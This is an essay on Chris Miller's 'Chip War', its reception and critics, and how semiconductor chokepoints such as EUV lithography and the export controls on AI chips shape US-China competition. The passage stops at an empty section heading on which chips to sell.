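# Chris Miller's "Chip War" and semiconductor chokepoints in AI competition

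## Miller's career and the argument of "Chip War"

Chris Miller is an American economic historian at Tufts University and the author of *Chip War: The Fight for the World's Most Critical Technology*. The book is a history of the semiconductor industry and of the governments that have tried to control it. Semiconductors, or chips, are pieces of silicon carrying tiny electrical switches that store and process data. Miller argues that access to the best chips has shaped military and economic power since the Cold War, and that the contest between the United States and China over AI now depends on the few companies that can make them. The book came out in October 2022, days before the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Miller has regularly commented on those restrictions since then.

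### From Soviet economics to chips

Miller began as a historian of Russia. His faculty profile, The Fletcher School's *Christopher Miller*, lists a Yale doctorate from 2015, a lectureship at the New Economic School in Moscow and a stint at the Carnegie Moscow Center. He wrote three books on Russia before turning to chips: *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy* (2016), on Mikhail Gorbachev and the Soviet collapse; *Putinomics* (2018), on money and power under Vladimir Putin; and *We Shall Be Masters* (2021), on Russia's turns towards East Asia since Peter the Great.

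Miller had studied Russia and came to semiconductors through his research on Cold War weapons. He looked at how much both superpowers spent on self-guiding missiles and concluded that much of the arms race was a race to build better computers. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in a 2023 interview, *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World*, that he began researching the book around 2015 or 2016, started writing in 2020 and finished in early 2022, when a worldwide chip shortage was at its worst.

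Miller is now professor of international history at Tufts's Fletcher School and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Simon & Schuster's author biography, *Chris Miller*, also describes him as a director at Greenmantle, a macroeconomic and geopolitical consultancy. His website says he advises businesses and asset managers there, and also advises semiconductor and other technology startups. *Dr. Chris Miller*, a biography published by the quantum-computing company PsiQuantum, also mentions investors among those he advises. Such work is common among policy scholars, but it matters to readers because Miller often comments on rules that can affect the value of chip companies.

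Since 2022, Miller has made much of his argument outside books. His website lists many *Financial Times* columns, as well as testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about "foundational" chips, the older and cheaper kinds used in cars and appliances. He has also written with Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, where Miller discusses chip policy at length.

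### How a chip is made

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Apple first design a chip, deciding what its circuits should do and where its transistors should go. A transistor is a switch that completes or interrupts a circuit, giving a 1 or a 0, and Miller told Klein that the main chip in a new iPhone had about 15 billion of them. Many designers build on blueprints licensed from Arm, a Japanese-owned British company. Designers also need software, because nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. Three firms (Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor, now part of Siemens) hold about three-quarters of the market for this software, according to Rahul Varman's 2023 review *What Do We Learn about Capitalism from Chip War?*, which takes most of its figures from the book.

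The finished design goes to a fab, a chip factory, which buys ultra-pure silicon wafers and special gases, often from Japan. In the fab, a lithography machine shrinks a large pattern and projects it onto the wafer, which Miller compares to using a microscope backwards. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. Other tools deposit films of material a few atoms thick, etch circuits into them and detect faults. The leading makers of these tools are three Californian firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Miller told the economics blog Noahpinion in a 2023 email interview, *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, that tools account for about 70 percent of the cost of a leading-edge fab.

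A processor also needs memory, which comes from different factories. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the three major producers of DRAM, the short-term memory in computers. AI chips use a stacked version called high-bandwidth memory, which sits right beside the processor so that data reaches the processor fast enough. In the last step, packaging, plants often located in Southeast Asia test the chips and enclose them with their electrical connections. The chips then typically go to China for assembly into a phone or computer.

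### Moore's Law and its cost

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year or two. He predicted that this would continue for another decade, and it continued for much longer. Moore's Law, as people came to call it, describes what the industry has achieved, and no physical principle guarantees it. Miller attributes the continued doubling to a feedback loop in which cheaper computing found new uses, and those uses brought in the money to shrink transistors further.

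Miller told Noahpinion in 2023 that the rate of improvement would hold and that chips in 2030 would be eight times as powerful. An eightfold gain in seven years means a doubling every 28 months. The rate he gave Klein the same year, a doubling every two years, would produce a little over an elevenfold gain by 2030. His forecast therefore implied some slowing, whether or not he intended it.

Whether the trend is holding depends on what one measures. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2024), in *Chip War*, a review for the *Journal of Economic History*, objects that Miller treats progress as a steady background trend. The doubling time for transistor density shortened in the mid-1990s and then lengthened, and density per area of silicon now means little because manufacturers build upwards. Flamm adds that the price of a chip, adjusted for quality, no longer falls quickly. This matters more for Miller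 than the exact doubling time because his feedback loop depends on falling prices. His forecast is also hard to score because "powerful" could mean more transistors, more speed or more calculation per dollar, and a chip could improve eightfold on one of these and much less on another.

Staying competitive in chipmaking has become much more expensive. Flamm estimates that a high-volume production line cost about $1 million in 1965, when 17 American companies made integrated circuits. A leading-edge fab cost $2 billion in 2001, when roughly three dozen firms worldwide were producing at that level. By 2024, a leading-edge fab cost about $15 billion and three firms remained.

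### The book's historical argument

Miller's history starts with missile and spacecraft programmes, which badly needed small, light computers and hardly cared about price. Early chips cost too much for most civilian uses. His main examples are the guidance computers for the Apollo spacecraft, which used chips from Fairchild Semiconductor, and the Minuteman II missile, which used chips from Texas Instruments. In 1965 the US Defense Department bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits. Within three years the computer industry was buying as many as the Pentagon, a shift Miller strongly emphasises. He told James Pethokoukis in *5 Quick Questions for AEI scholar Chris Miller* that governments can pay for the science, but companies are needed to spread a technology through society. Flamm thinks Miller passes too quickly over the many later defence programmes that subsidised research and bought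 the results.

The Soviet Union had capable physicists, and in 1959 the CIA put it only two to four years behind the United States. In the early 1960s it founded Zelenograd, a closed city outside Moscow meant to rival Silicon Valley, and then told its engineers to copy American chips. Miller argues that copying could not work because the Americans had moved on by the time a copy was ready, and Soviet factories had no mass consumer market to gain experience from. Flamm accepts that copying failed but thinks Miller blames one Moscow official too much, since many private firms that tried to follow the leader also did badly. A chipmaker's costs fall as its cumulative output rises, so whoever starts early keeps an advantage. Flamm also doubts that the Soviet failure was as complete as Miller suggests. In the mid-1980s the US National Security Agency found bugs in typewriters at the American embassy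 in Moscow, and their circuits impressed its engineers. The Soviet military seems to have got what it needed at very high cost, while civilian industry went short. This qualifies Miller's verdict on Soviet engineering but leaves his point about scale intact, and arguably strengthens it.

Japan did have the scale, and by the 1980s its companies were beating American ones in memory chips, with government backing and cheap capital. By 1990 Japan accounted for half of the world's investment in chipmaking. Then its share of DRAM fell from 90 percent to 20 percent within a decade. Miller told Noahpinion that the firms had chased market share while hardly any of them made money, and that they had neglected software, which left them in a commodity business where they competed on price. He thinks China is also chasing market share without making money.

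This is probably the weakest part of the history. Varman points out that Miller never mentions the Plaza Accord of 1985, the currency agreement that led to a steep rise in the yen and made Japanese exports more expensive. The omission is odd, because a strong yen would hurt exporters most in the kind of price-driven market Miller describes. Flamm criticizes Miller's account of the US recovery, which gives much of the credit to Micron's entry into memory, when most of the growth in American sales in the 1990s came from other products, especially microprocessors. Miller also says little about SEMATECH, the research consortium that Washington helped fund, or about its later role in shortening the gap between generations of chipmaking equipment from three years to two.

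American firms had meanwhile been moving work to Asia. Fairchild opened an assembly plant in Hong Kong in the 1960s to find cheaper labour, and later expanded to Singapore and Malaysia. Manufacturing moved after assembly, and the US share of world chip production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 13 percent in 2010, although American companies kept most of the design software and many of the tools. The United States still took 39 percent of the industry's total value, counting design, tools and intellectual property, according to the figures Varman gives.

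Much of the most advanced manufacturing ended up with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Morris Chang, who had spent almost three decades at Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 at the invitation of Taiwan's government. The state put up 48 percent of the capital, and the Dutch company Philips contributed $58 million and a technology licence for a 27.5 percent stake. Wealthy Taiwanese supplied the rest after the government "asked" them to. Chang promised never to design chips. Because TSMC did not compete with its customers, rival designers could all use it, and each additional order gave it more data for improving its process. By 2023, Miller told Klein, it was making 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Flamm asks why nobody built such a foundry in the United States first. He also notes that Taiwan tried to build a memory industry in the 1990s with government backing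 and failed. Government support therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Miller gives few details of what TSMC received over the years.

Miller gives almost a third of the book to China, which assembles most of the world's electronics but imports the valuable parts. It spends more on imported chips than on imported oil, and its chip imports cost $260 billion in 2017. Since 2014, Beijing has spent billions a year trying to rely less on foreign chips. But the chips China does produce are made almost entirely on imported machines, and Miller's later chapters show Washington exploiting that dependence. In 2018 it cut off the supply of American tools to Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker accused of stealing Micron's designs, and production there collapsed. In 2020 it barred the telecoms company Huawei from buying chips made with US technology.

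### Reception and influence

*Chip War* won the *Financial Times* Business Book of the Year award for 2022, the Council on Foreign Relations' Arthur Ross prize for 2023 and a history prize from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2024. It topped a *Fortune* survey of chief executives' reading in 2023. Brennan Gallagher (2023), a US Air Force officer, reviewed the book for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. In November 2026 *Variety* reported that the film-maker Darren Aronofsky would produce a documentary based on the book and Theo Anthony would direct it.

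This evidence shows that powerful people read the book, but not that it changed their decisions, and the dates make that less likely. The US government had acted against Fujian Jinhua and Huawei years before publication, and Miller wrote about both cases in the book. Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American fabs, in the summer of 2022. The October controls followed the book by only a few days, so officials must have drafted them before it came out. At the prize ceremony, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Arthur Ross Book Award*, the host joked that the Biden administration had read *Chip War* and then acted. Miller accepted the chronology and said that "correlation versus causation we can debate". It is safer to say that he gave a wide audience the vocabulary for a policy already under way. He may have had more effect on later decisions, since by then Congress was asking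 for his testimony.

### What the critics dispute

Reviewing the book in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2023, the economist Barry Eichengreen praised the storytelling but noted that Miller had finished before the October controls. Miller therefore reached no conclusion, Eichengreen wrote, on whether such controls would hold back China's chip industry or provoke Beijing into spending more or moving against Taiwan. Tim Stevens partly defends Miller in the *Literary Review*, saying that he writes as a historian and is not necessarily trying to solve the problems he describes. The paperback listed by Porchlight Books adds material on the CHIPS Act and the controls, and in 2023 Miller told Noahpinion that the controls would probably delay China at the most advanced level. Eichengreen's point still holds for the original text, where Miller shows that the United States could cripple a particular company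 but not that it could hold back a country for a decade.

Varman, who teaches at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and wrote for the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, criticises the book on different grounds. He admires its detail and reads it as evidence of monopoly capitalism, in which a few giant firms depend on public research, cheap labour and state protection. He objects that Miller treats war as a normal setting for business. For example, Miller presents the precision of American missiles in the 1991 Gulf War as a triumph for the chip, while newspapers at the time reported that many bombs had probably missed. Varman also faults him for never asking whether exponential growth can continue on a finite planet. On monopoly, Miller told the Council on Foreign Relations that the technology dictates the concentration, because only specialists can manage work this complex. Both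 men may be describing the same thing, since the $15 billion cost of entry in Flamm's figures results from the engineering and also keeps rivals out.

Other reviewers mostly point out the book's limits. In *Chip War*, a review for an Oxford student journal, Paul Squatrito wanted more on the European Union, India and the energy chipmaking uses. *Chip War*, a review in The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the industry's history, describes the book as two in one, written from a US policymaker's viewpoint. The Claremont Institute's reviewer questions the purpose of the American campaign, arguing that Beijing will keep to the status quo unless Taiwan moves towards sovereignty, but credits Miller with seeing that alleged spying was not the real issue in the Huawei story.

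Flamm raises the objection most relevant to current policy. Miller plays down Western export controls as a cause of Soviet backwardness, yet calls similar restrictions on China a potentially "devastatingly powerful weapon". Flamm says the reader is left wondering what changed. Flamm's own review offers part of an answer. As chips grew more complex, the makers of tools and materials split off into separate industries, and latecomers had to import more things. Over the same decades, the number of companies at the leading edge fell from dozens to three. If these changes explain the difference, the case for controls depends on how hard each of those suppliers is to replace.

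## What makes a step in the chip supply chain a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny it to others. How hard those suppliers are to replace is only part of the matter. A government also has to be able to give them orders, and to notice when their goods end up in the wrong hands. Miller's cases suggest five conditions:

- Few companies supply the step.
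- The target cannot build or find a substitute for years.
- A government can direct the suppliers, or can persuade an ally to do it.
- Somebody can detect diversion, meaning sales that reach a banned buyer through a third party.
- The target's retaliation costs less than the controls gain.

This list organises Miller's examples and is not his own definition. He comes closest to a general test in a February 2026 lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, which Regan (2026) describes in *Chips and Chokepoints*. He used the term "supply elasticity" to explain that dependence matters little when a good has several sources or when producers can easily make more of it. This covers the first two conditions but leaves out politics. He also said that no country can make even a moderately advanced chip alone, so the United States depends on others too. Taiwan had 52 percent of the world's capacity for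 chips at 5 nanometres and below in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve (2025), and an earthquake there would hurt American buyers badly.

### EUV lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography meets the conditions better than anything else in the industry. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026), an EUV machine produces light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. Almost every known material absorbs this light, so the machine has to steer it onto the wafer with extremely precise mirrors instead of ordinary lenses. One machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts.

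ASML is still the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Miller told Noahpinion in 2023 that the company needed three decades to develop the technology, and succeeded only by working closely with the chipmakers that would use it, such as TSMC and Intel. The market is also tiny, at a few dozen advanced machines a year for a handful of customers, so a second firm would have little chance of recovering thirty years of spending.

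Miller put the chance of China buying an ASML EUV lithography machine through a third country at "close to zero". Each machine fills several aircraft, and ASML staff stay on site to keep it running. He thinks copying one would be easier than smuggling one but still extremely hard, with reliability the hardest part. Suppose a machine had 200,000 parts, each failing once a year on average. Something would break about 23 times an hour, so the machine would almost never run. To limit failures to one a week, each part would have to last 200,000 weeks on average, or about 3,800 years.

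This calculation somewhat overstates how long each part must last, because it assumes that every part is essential and that technicians never replace worn parts before they break. But if only a tenth of the parts mattered, each would still have to last about 380 years. Stolen drawings would not help much in achieving this reliability, because engineers learn which parts fail by running machines in working fabs.

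Chinese progress so far fits Miller's account. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source that it says has 90 percent Chinese content. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production and names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. That forecast covers only the light source, and experts doubt that China can develop a viable complete machine within a decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Huawei is also working on the problem. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, confirmed in October that Chinese EUV lithography is being developed, according to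 WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

### Design software

Chip-design software seems to be a weaker chokepoint, even though Washington can order its three main suppliers to stop selling. The Trump administration halted their sales to China in spring 2025 but had let them resume by August.

Software is much easier to divert than a machine, though, because it doesn't have to be physically shipped. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, cites interviews with students at Tsinghua University's chip school, who said they got around the restrictions easily. They used Cadence and Synopsys programs through back channels or special licences, then sent their designs to TSMC for manufacture. Student projects are much simpler than commercial AI processors, and a company using unlicensed copies would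 presumably miss the vendor's updates and support.

### What China can make without EUV

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC had no EUV machines and used immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography instead. This method uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and puts a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

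Even so, a single exposure cannot print the finest features of a 7-nanometre chip. SMIC therefore used multi-patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn on the same layer. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each where EUV would need one. They estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC. Each extra exposure also adds a risk of misaligning the pattern and ruining the chip. At 5 nanometres, they estimate that SMIC's costs are 40 to 50 percent higher than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of its chips are usable.

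Many American politicians took Huawei's phone as proof that the controls had failed. Miller drew a narrower conclusion. At the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2024, he said that controls could "throw sand in the gears" of China's effort, a more modest image than the "devastatingly powerful weapon" in his book. He and Jordan Schneider blamed "tough rules—but leaky enforcement" for letting American technology reach Huawei's suppliers. Lind and Mastanduno describe the phone as containing no US technology, but that can be true only of its parts, because SMIC made the processor on imported equipment.

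SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 percent of it from China, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-owned *Global Times*. But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive credited for the result were power-management chips, speciality memory and controllers. These are mostly supporting parts, so the record revenue is weak evidence about SMIC's most advanced processes.

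Fedasiuk and Torres try to estimate China's capacity to make advanced chips from the machines its firms buy. They calculate that Chinese firms bought about 90 of the 129 immersion lithography machines ASML shipped in 2024, enough for several million 7-nanometre wafers. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Since a wafer holds dozens of large dies, the estimated capacity is many times what Huawei needs, yet they also put China's output at 1 to 2 percent of that of the US-led chip industry. The estimate is best read as a ceiling, because some of those machines are surely making simpler chips, and low yields and shortages of memory and packaging probably limit China more than the number of lithography machines does.

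China's toolmakers have advanced unevenly. Miller said in 2023 that they were behind in every category, often by a lot. This now looks dated for etching and deposition, where *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) finds strong sales. In lithography, the same article reports a target of five immersion machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML, and an EUV prototype that has made no chips. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), Shanghai Aishengna has delivered the first five immersion machines, and the 28-nanometre programme they belong to has reached testing in fabs. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) reports a plan for about 20 machines in 2027.

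Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says it buys more than 90 percent of the key components for its chip-printing machines in China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That percentage is not very informative, because one missing part can stop production. Another Shanghai firm, Yuliangsheng, co-developed the advanced DUV machine that SMIC is testing, and the machine's projection lenses come from the German company Zeiss, though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, according to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*.

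Using a chokepoint may also weaken it. Imran Khalid, a columnist at Foreign Policy In Focus, accepts that the controls delayed China by years but argues that each tightening prompted more state investment in domestic tools. Miller had answered a similar argument in 2023, telling Noahpinion that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency predated the controls and that nobody had explained to him how they would make its policy smarter. Huawei's recent role offers a possible explanation. Stanciuc describes the company funding lithography suppliers and getting their unproven machines into fabs, a coordinating job that nobody had done before. A fab that can buy freely from ASML has little reason to accept a worse machine while its maker learns to improve it. The controls gave Chinese fabs a reason to do so, although Beijing's ambition and funding came first.

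### Why allies matter

The United States does not make EUV machines, so it needs the Dutch government to keep them from China. Since 2019, the Netherlands has refused to let ASML ship one there. Washington has some leverage because it claims authority under the Foreign Direct Product Rule over foreign goods made with American technology, and ASML's light sources come partly from Cymer, a company in California. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch accepted limits on chip technology exports only "under significant duress".

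The allies were slower to restrict older machines. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States reached an informal agreement in January 2023, three months after the first American controls on the whole Chinese industry. Japan then restricted a broad range of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands required licences for advanced immersion machines but did not complete its controls until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres count the delay as a two-year window in which Chinese firms could stockpile. ASML had a financial reason not to hurry, since China brought in nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue.

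South Korea has passed no comparable controls, although its companies have cut advanced chip exports to comply with American controls. Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories in China, and Washington gave them and TSMC waivers to keep equipping their Chinese plants below the most advanced level. SK Hynix's chairman said the company would not recover from losing the Chinese market.

Two gaps remain in the lithography controls. Many restrictions apply only to named companies, so an unlisted firm can still buy machines, and ASML still services machines already in China, which need specialised maintenance about every six months. Fedasiuk and Torres want to control machines according to what they can print, presume denial of export licences for all of China, and end the servicing. In 2023 Miller was wary of going this far because he thought controls on less advanced technology work less well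 when China has more of its own to use instead. Chinese firms are aiming to make five immersion machines a year, so his objection does not yet apply to immersion lithography, though it may in a few years.

### The Cold War comparison

Lind and Mastanduno doubt that any such coalition can hold. They compare it with CoCom, the informal committee that the United States and its allies used to restrict technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its lists grew well beyond military goods, its members quarrelled, and restricted technology still reached the bloc. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Soviet Union still fell behind, mainly because its planned economy could not use what it had acquired. Lind and Mastanduno cite Miller's account of Soviet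 copying on this point. Chinese firms are far better at using acquired technology, as their success in solar panels and batteries shows. China is also a far more important customer than the Soviet bloc was. The Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Their evidence of leaks today concerns chips, software, trade secrets and recruited engineers. They do not report an EUV machine reaching China, so this evidence does not contradict Miller's confidence on that point. One of their Cold War cases challenges it more. In the 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian company sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which made Soviet submarines quieter. Those machines were also bulky and specialised, but they got through because the suppliers were willing to sell. An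 EUV machine is hard to smuggle as long as ASML and the Dutch government want to stop it.

In his 2024 report on Russia, Miller called for a new multilateral control regime that includes all of America's allies. His critics Lind and Mastanduno advise against one because it would force countries that trade heavily with China to choose sides, and some might refuse.

### Western chips in Russian weapons

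Ordinary chips meet almost none of the conditions. Many suppliers make them, distributors resell them by the million, and the same chip can go into a washing machine or a missile. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies cut off chip sales to Russia. But Russia's weapons mostly use consumer-grade chips, which it could still buy through other countries. That made it less vulnerable than it looked from its own factories, which work at 65 nanometres, about fifteen years behind American ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

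In *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia*, Miller found that over 80 percent of the chips Russia bought after the invasion of Ukraine came directly from China, usually in breach of American law. Smuggling did not surprise him, but he thought the biggest enforcement failure was that China kept selling openly and Western governments would not use political capital to stop it.

He did find an effect on price. Russia paid $1,411 per kilogram of chips in 2021 and $2,730 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nearly 90% of chips used in Russia come from China*. Price by weight is a crude measure, because a shift towards costlier chips would raise it even if no chip's price rose. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2024) found that Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods, which include much besides chips, were worth $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent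 less than before the sanctions. If the prices of all those goods had risen as much as the price of chips per kilogram, the quantity would have fallen by more than half. Nobody knows whether they did, but supplies may have fallen more than spending did.

Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Should Crack Down on Chinese Chip Suppliers to Russia* (2024) reported that Miller recommended more frequent sanctions on the Russian and Chinese firms supplying chips to Russia, and pressure on foreign distributors to spend more on compliance. He saw a better chokepoint further up the chain, in the Western spare parts and materials that Russia's few chip factories still depend on. Those factories supply much of the country's defence industry, and fewer companies make the parts and materials than make chips.

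### China's own chokepoints

China supplies most of the world's gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in radar, fibre optics and some kinds of chips. It has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. It has an even stronger hold on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. Almost all commercial deposits of the heavy rare earths, which magnets need to withstand high temperatures, are in southern China and Myanmar. Bedford (2025) attributes China's dominance to decades of state strategy as well as geology.

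In April 2025, during a tariff fight with Washington, Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths. Shipments stopped while exporters waited for approval, and Ford had to halt a factory, according to Chatham House's *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's military primacy* (2025). In October Beijing also required licences from foreign firms supplying rare earths produced in China or processed abroad with Chinese technology. Chinese companies control more than 90 percent of the world's processing capacity, according to Chatham House's *China's new restrictions on rare earth exports send a stark warning* (2025).

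Miller called this "a new kind of trade war" in the title of a 2025 *Financial Times* column listed on his website. The political scientist Henry Farrell points out in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, that China was closely copying the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which Washington had used to claim authority over chips made abroad. But each government could now cut off something the other badly needed, which was new.

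Beijing's advantage is that it can direct its suppliers without persuading any allies, but others can eventually replace those suppliers. New mines and refineries are slow, expensive and dirty, but they do not require anyone to reinvent the most complex machine in the world. *The Economist* argued in August 2025 that restricting rare-earth supplies would eventually hurt Beijing (*Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire*), though the tactic worked in the short run. That summer, Washington let American firms resume selling chip-design software to China, along with an Nvidia AI chip it had blocked in April, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals.

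## Chip export controls as a lever in AI competition

Miller's argument for restricting AI chips is that AI progress needs computing power on a scale that requires advanced chips, and the United States and its allies control the supply of those chips. They can therefore slow China's AI progress by refusing to sell China those chips.

Miller's evidence for the link between AI and computing power is mostly historical. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in August 2025, he said that for the past 50 years anyone who wanted advanced AI has needed a lot of advanced computing. In his February 2026 lecture, according to Regan, he said that when he asked ChatGPT how AI works, the answer covered models, data and architecture but left out computing power, which he considers the main driver. The history is good evidence that more computing helps, but weaker evidence of how far a country with less must fall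 behind, because better algorithms can get more out of the same chips.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* (2025) that total computing power is what counts, which is the power of each chip times the number of chips. A country with worse chips can link more of them, as Huawei does in its CloudMatrix system, and McGuire's estimates assume that Huawei loses nothing by doing so. China could therefore manage without the best chips if it had an enormous number of decent ones, but without EUV lithography, SMIC struggles to make the best chips or to make decent ones in such numbers.

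### The October 2022 controls

Miller explains the motive for the controls in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, a July 2025 essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. Washington had been trying to keep China's chip industry behind since 2018. In October 2022 it began to target AI specifically, restricting both AI chips, which were mostly American, and the tools for making them. Officials had been following "scaling laws", the observed pattern that AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power. If the pattern held, a country short of chips would struggle to build the best models.

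Chip export controls have to set a limit on how powerful a chip may be, and companies then design chips that fall just below it. After Washington tightened the controls in 2023, Nvidia produced the H20 for Chinese customers. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND who appeared with Miller on ChinaTalk, said the H20 did about a seventh as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100. But it could read and write memory faster than the H100, because the rules did not limit memory speed.

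### Miller's 2025 assessment

In the AI Frontiers essay, Miller reaches different conclusions about how the controls had affected Chinese chipmaking, Chinese AI models and China's ability to supply AI infrastructure abroad.

Miller thinks the controls badly slowed China's chipmaking. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch had allowed the sale, and would probably have bought many more, with Beijing adding public money. He estimates that SMIC would then have made far more advanced AI chips than Samsung, Intel or anyone else except TSMC. Western firms would have invested less because they expected low prices. Chinese memory makers would also have been closer to producing the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei now mostly buys or smuggles from abroad.

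Nobody can check this estimate, and it assumes that SMIC would have learned to run EUV machines well, which even Intel and Samsung have found hard. McGuire offers some support for the general idea. In 2019 Huawei designed an AI chip that was on paper the most powerful in the world, and TSMC made it. After Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei's next AI chips were substantially worse. Huawei could evidently design good chips, so manufacturing was the problem.

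Miller concluded that the controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in the quality of Chinese models. Models from Alibaba and DeepSeek were scoring about as well as American ones on standard tests. He allowed that the gap might widen as American firms built larger data centres, but it had narrowed over the previous three years.

He found that the controls had sharply limited China abroad. Huawei had too few chips to offer other countries much. The only example he found of such an offer was a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government announced and then retracted. Nearly all AI data centres outside China ran on Western chips.

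The essay also gives three figures for China's chip supply. The table adds Huawei's reported plan for 2026, which McGuire discusses.

| Chips | What the figure counts | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | AI chips Huawei would make, according to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | 2025 |
| About 1 million | Downgraded Nvidia chips China reportedly imported legally | 2024 |
| Over 2 million | Chips a shell company obtained illegally from TSMC for Huawei | Total up to 2024 |
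| 600,000 | AI chips Huawei reportedly planned to make | 2026 |

These figures are not shares of one total, because the TSMC figure covers more than a year and the others are annual. The units may differ too. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two processors packaged together. If the TSMC figure counts single processors, two million of them would make at most a million 910Cs. Similarly, the 600,000 chips in Huawei's 2026 plans would need 1.2 million processors at two per chip, which fits fairly well with the company's target of 1.6 million.

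McGuire thought in 2025 that Huawei would keep falling further behind Nvidia. According to the two companies' published plans, Nvidia's best chip in 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. If Nvidia made 7 to 8 million of these chips, Huawei would have to make about 200 million of its own to match their total computing power. For simplicity, he assumed that each company would make only its best chip. That is unrealistic, but correcting it would hardly close the gap.

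By late 2026 the largest uncertainty was how many American chips China was using despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip and the equipment around it use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

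### DeepSeek and the cost of serving users

DeepSeek's experience suggests that a chip shortage can hurt a company's service more than its models. Training a model is one large calculation that ends when the model is finished. Inference, or running the model for users, takes computing power every time somebody uses it, so the computing power required grows with the number of users. DeepSeek trained R1, a model good enough to compete with American ones, but after releasing it in early 2025 the company had to restrict access for outside developers. Miller presumes that it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

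Miller also reports that as many as 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage. This was partly because state-owned telecoms companies had bought many of the chips and ran their data centres poorly. He suggests the controls may even have encouraged these purchases by signalling to state firms that AI chips were important, though he calls the evidence weak.

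Training and serving have since become harder to separate. Newer "reasoning" models generate long chains of reasoning before answering, which takes a lot of computing power during serving. Developers then use some of that text to train the next model. Heim argued that this made the H20 more valuable than its processing speed suggests, because its fast memory matters most when a model is producing text. A policy that restricts only training would therefore be hard to design.

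### Which chips to sell

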